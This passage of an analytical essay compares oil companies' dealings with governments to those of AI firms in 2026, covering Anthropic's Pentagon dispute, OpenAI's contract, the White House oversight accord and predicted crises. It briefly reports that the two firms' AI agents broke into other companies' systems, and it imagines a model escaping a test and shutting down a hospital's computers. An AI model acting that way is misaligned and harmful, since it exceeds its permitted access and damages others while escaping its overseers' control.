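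Michael was still calling Anthropic a risk on 20 November. He told CNBC that the company would not let the department use its software for "battlefield management applications" or weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Those restrictions are much broader than the two in the court record. Amodei had written in February that the military was already using Claude for operational planning, and he had defended partially autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine. Michael may have been thinking of the terms for ordinary customers, or he may have exaggerated.

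### What OpenAI's contract allowed

Hours after the department broke with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon. Amodei told employees in a memo that the agreement's safeguards were "safety theater" and that much of what OpenAI and the department said about them was "straight up lies". He was angry and had just lost the business to a competitor, so he was not an impartial judge of the deal.

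In an account of its limits published on 8 July, OpenAI said its contracts with the department did not allow its technology to be used for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons systems or for making high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Two of these closely resemble the limits the department had refused to accept from Anthropic.

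The resemblance may be misleading. A ban on using AI "to direct" an autonomous weapon could still allow a model to analyze the images that another program uses to choose a target. A contract could define mass surveillance so narrowly that it covers only what is already illegal. In that case, OpenAI would in effect have accepted "all lawful uses", and Amodei's complaint would be fair.

The department may instead have accepted real limits from a company that had not argued with it in public. Hegseth told Amodei that the department's other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns. Lin's finding that the government wanted to make an example of Anthropic also fits this explanation. OpenAI's statement is a summary, though, and the exact wording of its contracts would be far better evidence.

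If OpenAI did get similar limits, the government could have accepted them from the start, and Anthropic's refusal looks less like a clash between a company's principles and its government's needs. Either way, OpenAI took on work that its government wanted done and that its competitor had just lost, so its agreement shows little about what it would refuse. Staff of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case.

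### The agencies that kept working with Anthropic

The rest of the government did not treat Anthropic as a danger for long. On 7 April the company announced Project Glasswing, a program to find and fix weaknesses in software using its new model, Mythos. It briefed senior officials before letting anyone outside the company use the model. On 17 April Amodei discussed possible cooperation at the White House. According to news reports from around then, NASA and the National Security Agency (NSA) were starting to use Mythos, although the NSA is part of the Defense Department.

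Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that the military also used Anthropic's models to support operations in the war with Iran after the contract talks had collapsed. In March, Michael signed the memorandum calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat. In May, he called its Mythos model "a separate national security moment" because it was so good at finding security flaws.

This cooperation continued after the company's defeat in Washington. By 1 December Anthropic had made a newer version, Mythos 5.2, available on Amazon's cloud service for American government work, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). Public-sector cybersecurity teams must pass Anthropic's own checks before using it. Approved customers can also use it there for work subject to American arms export rules.

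Anthropic said that some members of its pilot program had reported at least 129,000 confirmed software flaws between April and July. The members counted these themselves, and the company did not say how many were serious or had been fixed. One member, the contractor Booz Allen, said a single analyst had used an earlier version to review eight working systems in 12 days, and that such a review had previously taken a larger team several months.

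Anthropic gave national security agencies much of this help for free, but that doesn't prove it was acting as the government's tool. It had started Glasswing itself, and it had good reason to make itself useful to Washington while suing the Defense Department. Officials who used Mythos would also find it harder to do without the company.

### What the refusal cost

Anthropic told the court that a full ban would eliminate between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and related customers. It estimated its total loss for 2026 at "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers asked whether the company was still safe to deal with. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year replaced Claude with a competitor's model for a project with the Food and Drug Administration.

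Lin's injunction stopped most of this after a month. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, valuing the company at almost $2 trillion. They had been priced at $83 and closed that day at $97.17, about 17 percent higher, but lost much of that gain by the next morning. Investors clearly thought Anthropic could prosper without the Defense Department. Anthropic's forecast may still have been right, because it assumed a ban that the courts had largely blocked.

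Anthropic still took a large risk when Amodei refused on 26 February, because it had no injunction at that point and Hegseth had threatened a penalty far larger than the $200 million contract. Refusing may have earned the company some goodwill from customers and employees, but a company concerned only with revenue would probably have signed, so the refusal is good evidence of independence.

The ban also harmed others. Trade associations told the court that their members had lost contracts and had to redesign products that contained Claude. The department had to start replacing Claude, whose abilities Hegseth had praised three days before he banned it.

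### The companies ask for rules

By September 2026 some AI companies were asking for more regulation than the president wanted. OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) had broken into other companies' systems. On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies and for coordination within the industry and between countries. Anthropic committed to bringing in the evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with the essay and promised to do the same, and Elon Musk, who runs the rival firm xAI, wrote "Dario is right".

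A company has a good reason to want binding rules if it thinks the technology is dangerous. Suppose two firms each need three more months to test a new model properly. If only one waits, it loses customers to the other, and the less tested model still comes out. If a law makes both wait, neither gains an advantage. Large companies may also want rules because smaller competitors would struggle to afford compliance, so a request for regulation can serve both the public and the company.

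Trump did not want to slow the industry. In late September he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and three days later he invited the industry's leaders to lunch.

### The text and force of the White House accord

Six executives signed the accord with Trump on 29 September: Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Several others came to the White House but did not sign, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Alex Karp of Palantir, a large military software company. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* says the document is one page long. The Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* says it is two pages long and calls it "thin on details".

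It asks companies that develop or deploy frontier models to set up four layers of oversight:

1. Internal controls to monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, especially with regard to cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. The controls should also keep models from breaking into other systems by accident.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and makes sure problems get fixed.
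3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the safeguards.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that oversees the controls and hears from both sets of reviewers.

Suppose a model escapes from a test and enters another company's network. The first layer should detect or prevent this, and the second should reveal why the controls failed. The auditor would then judge whether the repair was good enough and report to the board committee. The committee could tell the managers to stop using the model. If the committee decided to do nothing, the accord would give the government no way to overrule it.

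The accord has no legal force. House Speaker Mike Johnson called it voluntary, while Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. When reporters asked why the rules were not tougher, Trump said the AI executives "love" America. He was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but did not say who would sit on it or what it could do.

The signatories agreed to meet regularly and develop common standards, which might later become law. This provision matters most to companies that wanted regulation, but it does not commit Congress or the president to anything. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

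### Did the companies give anything up?

The president wanted the companies to regulate themselves and appear with him while they promised to do it. All six did so, but the accord required little of them. Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to admit outside evaluators, and the accord left each company to run its own controls. Neither newspaper's account of the text mentions a penalty or a duty to report problems to the government.

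Amodei and Altman had also asked for more than this. Their companies might have signed because they thought a weak agreement was better than none, or because no AI company wanted to be left out. The second reason must have been strong for Amodei. He signed four days after the D.C. Circuit ruled against his company, next to a president who had called its staff "Leftwing nut jobs". Refusing would have harmed him more than signing did, so his signature is only weak evidence that Anthropic had become more obedient.

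OpenAI kept asking for binding rules. On 20 October it wrote to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to support requiring annual independent audits and "effective shutdown controls" for AI models, according to Broadband Breakfast. The audits resemble the third layer of the accord, except that a state could enforce them. In July the company had also supported federal testing of advanced models. An order Trump signed on 2 June had set up such testing under the National Security Agency, but only for companies that volunteer.

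California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November over how it tests its models, even though the company supported audits. OpenAI called the suit unfair. It had promised the president that it would police itself, but that promise did not bind a state government.

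## What decided whether companies obeyed, and whether AI firms face the same conditions

The table below lists the answers to the four questions for each episode. Refusals count as "yes" in the fourth column because a company that refuses a request acts as it would have without one.

| Episode | What the home government wanted, and whether it said so | What the company did | Same if unasked? | Who bore the cost |
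|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aramco's owners, 1943 | To buy the concession; said so | Refused | Yes | Nobody directly |
| Aramco, 1950 | To keep the Saudi king content; said so privately | Gave him half the profits | Probably, given the tax credit | American taxpayers |
| Anglo-Iranian, to early 1951 | Oil for pounds, and tax revenue; gave no clear instruction | Was slow to offer Iran half the profits | Yes | Iran, then the company |
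| American majors in Iran, 1954 | To have them join the consortium; said so | Joined | Probably not | Almost nobody; the majors gained |
| Price talks, 1970–71 | Washington wanted no showdown; said so | Settled | Probably, but later | European and Japanese consumers |
| Aramco, 1973 | Washington gave no comparable order | Enforced the Saudi ban | No; it obeyed the king | Customers in many countries |
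| BP and Shell, 1973 | Full supplies for Britain; said so, but not in writing | Refused, except for BP's secret diversion | Yes, except for the diversion | All their customers; BP lost about £3 million |
| BP and Shell, Rhodesia | To stop the oil by law, while tolerating the exchange with Total | Kept the oil flowing | Yes | Rhodesians and British taxpayers |
| Gulf in Angola, 1975–76 | To stop payments to the MPLA; said so privately | Put the money in escrow | Probably not | Mostly Angola |
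| ERAP in Iraq, 1967 | Oil outside the majors' control; founded ERAP to get it | Signed with Baghdad | Probably | IPC's other owners |
| Elf in Africa | French influence; mostly unwritten | Made secret payments, some of which its executives stole | Partly | Elf's shareholders and probably Africans |
| Idemitsu, 1953 | To avoid the deal, though it did not forbid it | Bought Iranian oil | Yes | Anglo-Iranian |
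| Japanese buyers, 1979 | To stop the spot purchases, after first seeing no problem | Twelve companies bought anyway | Yes | Probably Japanese consumers |
| Conoco in Iran, 1995 | To end the contract; made it law | Withdrew | No | Conoco |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | "All lawful uses"; said so, with a deadline | Refused | Yes | Anthropic and some contractors |
| Six AI and chip companies, September 2026 | A public promise to police themselves; said so | Signed | Partly | Almost nobody |

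Companies clearly or probably changed course for their home government in only four of these episodes: the majors in 1954, BP with its diversion, Gulf, and Conoco. Only Conoco gave up a great deal, and it would have broken the law by going ahead. But the table probably understates obedience, because a company that quietly does what officials ask leaves fewer records than one that argues with them.

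### Six conditions in the oil cases

The best explanation of why Aramco enforced an embargo against its owners' own country is that King Faisal could take away its concession. But other companies did put their wells at risk. Gulf withheld its payments while the MPLA held Cabinda, and Shell let Libya shut down all its production there before it settled. Both had oil elsewhere, while Aramco had only Saudi Arabia. A threat of seizure therefore works best on a company with few assets elsewhere. A government can also threaten a company's share of its domestic market, which is how France got its way with BP and Shell in 1973.

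Eric Drake's demand for written instructions at Chequers suggests a second condition, that companies obey when a government gives a specific order and takes responsibility for it. Conoco's case fits this condition. But Harold Ickes told Aramco's owners exactly what he wanted in 1943, and they refused, as Anthropic refused Pete Hegseth in 2026. Neither refusal broke a law, because Ickes was making an offer and Hegseth was demanding a change to a contract. Rhodesia is a harder counterexample, because Britain had banned the oil trade by law and Shell and BP rearranged the trade to avoid the law's reach. An order therefore needs legal force and a government that intends to enforce it. Gulf apparently gave way without an order, so one isn't always necessary.

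A divided government is easier to refuse, especially if one part of it will protect the company from another. The State Department's doubts helped Aramco's owners resist Ickes. Congress opposed Henry Kissinger's policy in Angola but did not protect Gulf, and Gulf complied. Companies can also help cause these divisions. American Foreign Relations' *The political economy of foreign oil policy*, an encyclopedia entry, argues that disputes between American agencies generally reflected disputes within the oil industry. The State Department spoke for the majors, while Congress often backed smaller domestic producers. In this account, the disputes put "strict limits on government actions".

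Governments also differed in how much they knew. *States, Firms, and Oil* (Kanwar 2000), a study based on the BP and Shell archives, finds that from 1939 to 1954 Britain had in effect "subcontracted" its foreign oil relations to the companies. They advised on policy and carried it out, so they often ended up making it. But better information would not always have changed what governments did. British officials learned about the exchange with Total in 1968 and let it continue. King Faisal relied on certificates that Aramco itself supplied, yet the company obeyed him because it could lose everything if he caught it cheating.

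How much a company stood to lose by obeying explains more of the table than anything else. Petrini reports that in August 1973 the oil consultant Walter Levy told Kissinger the companies would go along with most increases if their customers ended up paying. Kissinger called the companies "politically irresponsible and, in fact, idiots", but going along made sense for them because it protected their access to oil at other people's expense.

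Conoco and Anthropic are exceptions to the theory that companies choose whichever option costs them less. Conoco obeyed although it lost a large contract, and Anthropic refused although signing would have been much cheaper. A fair test of the theory has to estimate the cost in money before the company decides. Otherwise, any refusal could be explained by some hidden loss the company avoided, such as Anthropic's principles or the trust of its staff, and the theory would explain nothing.

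Finally, the number of companies mattered, though it affected what obedience achieved more than whether companies obeyed. Saudi Arabia could police its embargo because only four companies owned Aramco. Conoco's withdrawal did not stop Iran from developing its fields, because Total took the contract. Rhodesia had only five suppliers, but Esso offered to serve the whole market, and South Africa could have supplied it too. Having few companies helps a government only if it can control all of them and customers have no other suppliers.

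These conditions often occurred together, so the cases can't show how much each one mattered. The two that seem to have mattered most are how much a company stood to lose by obeying and whether a government could seize something the company couldn't replace.

### Krasner, Vernon and the theory of capture

The political scientist Stephen Krasner argued in *Defending the National Interest* (1978) that states have aims of their own, beyond the sum of what their businesses and voters want. He studied American policy on foreign raw materials and concluded that officials cared most about broad foreign policy goals, then about secure supplies, and least about competition and low prices. He gave most weight to cases where officials and companies disagreed, because almost any theory can explain agreement.

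Krasner found that the result depended on who had to act. Companies could often block the government when it needed something from them, such as their agreement to let it buy into Aramco. But when they wanted the government to use force, they usually could not persuade it. Krasner was writing about the United States, but his argument also fits Clement Attlee's refusal to send troops to Abadan. Rhodesia is harder to fit, because Britain either failed to pursue its aim of stopping the oil or cared more about avoiding a confrontation with South Africa. Britain's actions alone can't settle which, since a government whose aims are inferred only from what it did will never appear to have failed to pursue them.

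Krasner, who worked mostly from secondary sources, thought the companies had prevailed in the Aramco affair through their influence in Congress. In *State power and industry influence*, Keohane (1982) reviewed three newer histories of the 1940s and found this account incomplete. One of the histories suggested that the industry's opposition would have made Ickes reconsider even without Congress. If so, a president who controlled Congress might still have failed to buy the shares.

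The economist Raymond Vernon, who wrote *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), thought companies and states were both legitimate but badly matched, because a company seeks profit around the world while a state has many goals and governs only its own territory. Eden (2000), in *The realist adjusts the sails*, shows that this argument was more careful than the one many people attribute to him, that companies were outgrowing states. Vernon (1993) later warned young authors against a title that "carries only half the message". The article *Sovereignty@Bay* agrees that the mainstream writing of that period did not predict the end of the nation-state and was mainly concerned with overlapping jurisdictions.

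In 1981 Vernon asked what states would do about companies that were "conduits through which other sovereigns exert their influence". This describes Aramco in 1973 very well, and also the South African subsidiaries of Shell and BP. It hardly applies to Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department, because no foreign government took part. Vernon also thought that European and Japanese companies were less independent of their governments than American ones. The oil cases only weakly support this, since BP refused Edward Heath and twelve Japanese companies ignored a ministry's request. Richard Samuels's idea of a bargain between the Japanese state and its companies fits better.

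According to the capture theory, business controls the government that is supposed to control it. The political scientist Robert Engler wrote, in the *New Republic* article that led to *The Politics of Oil*, that the American industry "knows how and when to use the state". *American Foreign Relations* goes further and argues that corporate power helped define officials' idea of the national interest. Officials seldom seriously considered reducing the country's use of oil. Once they had decided that it needed more foreign oil, the majors became "vehicles of the national interest" because they could find and deliver it.

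In *British Imperialism and Oil*, a Marxist history of BP, Hobbs (2019) distinguishes two kinds of ties between companies and governments. Business people may take government posts, or the government may depend on a company's contribution to the economy. Hobbs finds that BP had stronger ties of both kinds with Britain than with the United States, and that Britain gave it more support abroad. With only two governments to compare, it is hard to tell whether that support came from these ties or from BP being British. Hobbs also argues that BP bought two American oil companies partly to get more help from Washington, so a company may be able to gain a second home government by buying companies in another country.

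Capture explains Britain's oil reviews well, and Harvey Feigenbaum found something similar in France. But capture doesn't explain why Attlee left Abadan or why Bill Clinton ended Conoco's contract. Louis Turner, who wrote about the oil companies in the 1970s, thought the majors had only "marginal influence" on diplomacy. Kanwar replies that there is a lot of room between marginal and dominant influence, and most of the cases fall there. Companies had the most influence when officials were choosing among methods the companies had described to them, and much less when a government was deciding whether to use force or outlaw a deal.

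### Technology firms as powers of their own

Some recent writers think technology companies have become more like states. Ian Bremmer and Vili Lehdonvirta, cited in Singh and Reuel's *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (2025), argue that these companies govern much of digital life. Singh and Reuel object that such work treats companies and states as opponents, when each can also strengthen the other. For example, a government may subsidize an AI company, and the company may supply the government with surveillance tools.

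In *The Technopolar World*, a student project at Columbia University, Aiken, Allen and colleagues (2025) sort technology companies into three roles. A company is an object when governments fight over it, an arena when others use its services for political ends, and an actor when it deliberately pursues political aims. They expect states to remain dominant, and conclude that companies can be actors "until governments decide otherwise".

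That conclusion is hard to test, because whenever a company succeeds in defying its government, one can say the government had not really decided yet. In February 2026 the American government did decide to punish Anthropic, and a court blocked most of the punishment. Aiken and colleagues also treat the oil companies of 1973 as tools that Arab governments used. That is accurate for Aramco, but it leaves out how BP, Shell and Exxon shared out the shortage by a rule of their own.

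### What a foreign government could seize from an AI firm

American companies now sell other governments "sovereign AI", which Nvidia defines as a nation's ability to produce AI with its own infrastructure, data and workforce. Nvidia is working with more than ten countries, and OpenAI has projects in Norway and the United Arab Emirates. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) compares these deals with Middle Eastern oil concessions. The host country provides land and electricity, but often gets its chips, models and technical training from foreign companies. The paper wrongly says that Aramco was a new name for Standard Oil of California, which was only one of its owners, but this doesn't affect the comparison.

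An AI company brings its valuable asset to the host country, whereas the oil was already in the ground there. An AI model consists mainly of weights, the numbers it learned in training, and a company can copy these like any other file, which Aramco could not do with the Saudi oil fields. If a company runs a model in ten data centers of equal size and a host government seizes one, the company loses a tenth of its computing capacity but can still serve customers from the other nine.

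Vernon called the oil companies' problem the obsolescing bargain. A company had a strong position before it invested, but once it had paid for the wells, the host government could demand better terms. AI firms should lose bargaining power more slowly, because a government that seizes a data center gets chips that will soon be out of date, and it will probably want the company's next model too.

But copying also creates a danger that oil companies did not face. If officials copied weights stored in their country, the company would still have the model but could never be sure it had recovered every copy. Under a 1954 settlement, foreign companies returned to Iran's oil fields and pumped the oil that was still there. No settlement could reverse the copying of a model as completely. A cautious company will therefore keep its best weights out of countries it doesn't trust, which leaves those governments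 with less to seize.

Many customers also depend more on the companies than the companies do on them. Yew and colleagues note that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control two-thirds of the world cloud computing market, and that such companies can cut customers off. They compare this with the oil contracts of the 1970s, which gave producing countries more formal ownership but often not enough access to the companies' operations to use it. This comparison understates what those countries could do, since Libya could order Occidental to pump less without understanding its accounts.

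A government can also pressure a company by cutting off its access to a large domestic market. Aiken and colleagues describe how Elon Musk's platform X refused to restrict certain accounts in Brazil, then gave in after a judge had it blocked across the country. Brazil controlled X's access to Brazilian users, much as France had controlled BP's access to French drivers, so it did not need to seize any computers.

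### What Washington can control

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and it can use similar rules to limit what an American company builds elsewhere. It had no control this strong over oil. Officials helped Aramco get scarce steel pipe in the 1940s, but a finished well could keep producing without Washington's permission, whereas a data center needs new chips to stay competitive.

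The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman introduced the term "weaponized interdependence" for this kind of leverage, in which a state uses networks that others depend on. But American control is incomplete, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes many of the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's government treats it as a strategic asset.

The US government is also taking a financial interest in some of these companies. It has signed revenue-sharing agreements with chipmakers, according to Phenomenal World (2026), which quotes Donald Trump as saying, "We should take stakes in companies when people need something." BP's history suggests that a stake would give Trump less control than he might expect. The British government owned about half of BP in 1973, but Prime Minister Edward Heath got only about three extra days' supply of oil from it. Revenue-sharing could also make the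 US government less willing to ban chip sales to a country, because it would lose its share of the revenue.

Governments can learn more about an AI model than British officials could about an oil field, because they can test the model themselves, as the Defense Department does with each new version of Claude. But tests show only how a model behaves under the conditions the testers thought of. Singh and Reuel note that companies with closed models can keep secret how they built and trained them. Their example, OpenAI's GPT-4, is now old, but companies can still do this. A government that wants to know why a model misbehaved may have to ask its maker, as British officials asked BP and Shell whether they were losing control of oil production.

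The American government is at least as divided over AI as it was over oil. The Defense Department called Anthropic a risk while other agencies adopted its models, and a federal judge stopped the wider ban. As in 1943, when a company refuses one official, others may protect it.

Although there are few frontier AI firms, they haven't acted together. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours. The government could therefore punish one company without losing access to frontier AI, although it had to start replacing a product it valued. Foreign customers may also have alternatives, including Chinese models and models whose weights anyone can download. If they do, an American company that obeys an order to cut them off may, like Conoco, lose the business to a competitor without changing what the customer can do.

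### Predictions for a crisis

If Washington legally orders an American AI company to cut off a named foreign customer, the company will probably comply within days, even if this is expensive. An AI company can block an online account far faster than an oil company could redirect a tanker, though it may be unable to recall a model already running on the customer's own machines. If officials only ask privately, and the customer is valuable, the company will probably ask for something in writing or let a partner go on supplying the customer.

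This prediction would be wrong if a company openly kept serving the customer while the order was in force. It would also be wrong if a company gave up a customer worth, say, 5 percent of its revenue because of an unwritten request that came with no compensation or threat. A lawsuit against the order would not count as disobedience, as long as the company complied in the meantime.

A demand from a host government should produce a different result. If the country provides a large market or data centers that the company can't quickly replace, the company will probably compromise on where it stores data and what its model may say there. It will not hand over the weights of its best model, because the host could keep using them after the dispute ended. If the country offers only a small market and a few data centers, the company will leave sooner than an oil company would have. These predictions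 would be wrong if a company handed over its best weights to save a single foreign site, or if one defied a country where it earned much of its revenue and continued to do so after losing access.

The third crisis is a serious incident, such as a model escaping from a test and shutting down a hospital's computers. Unless outsiders already have access to the company's records, the government's first account of the cause will come mostly from the company. The company will quickly admit what the hospital can see for itself but will be slower to reveal embarrassing facts that only its staff know. BP and Shell behaved this way over Rhodesia, and Aramco failed to tell the American embassy that its secret deliveries to the navy had stopped.

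OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed break-ins by their own agents, which is already some evidence against this prediction. The disclosures are less surprising because the companies whose systems the agents entered might have discovered the break-ins anyway. The prediction would be wrong if AI companies repeatedly and promptly reported damaging facts that no outsider could have found and no law required them to report.

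### A prediction for negotiations

Governments that negotiate limits on AI will probably want the companies to take part, since the companies know the most about the models. If officials have no strong technical staff of their own, the agreement will mostly require things that the leading companies already do or can make their customers pay for, as happened in the oil price talks of 1971.

Countries without frontier AI firms will probably look for suppliers of their own. Petrini quotes a French planning paper of January 1971 that called it essential for European oil to come largely from groups under European authority. People who call for sovereign AI have a similar motive, but a country that responds by renting an American cloud will still depend on an American company.

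The companies may also want a joint position, such as a promise to delay more powerful models until all of them have finished certain tests. American antitrust law makes such an agreement risky, so without a waiver or a new law they will probably limit themselves to similar public statements and voluntary standards.

A waiver that made a common front legal would not be enough to make it last. The oil companies formed their front in January 1971 with a waiver, and it began to split within days. AI companies would also need some version of the insurance in the Libyan Producers' Agreement, such as a promise not to take over the contracts of a competitor that the government had blacklisted for keeping to the joint position.

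This prediction would be wrong if, without a waiver or a law to protect them, American AI companies signed a binding agreement with each other to delay their models. It would also be wrong if they had a waiver but no such insurance, and stayed united after a government singled out one of them and offered its business to the rest.
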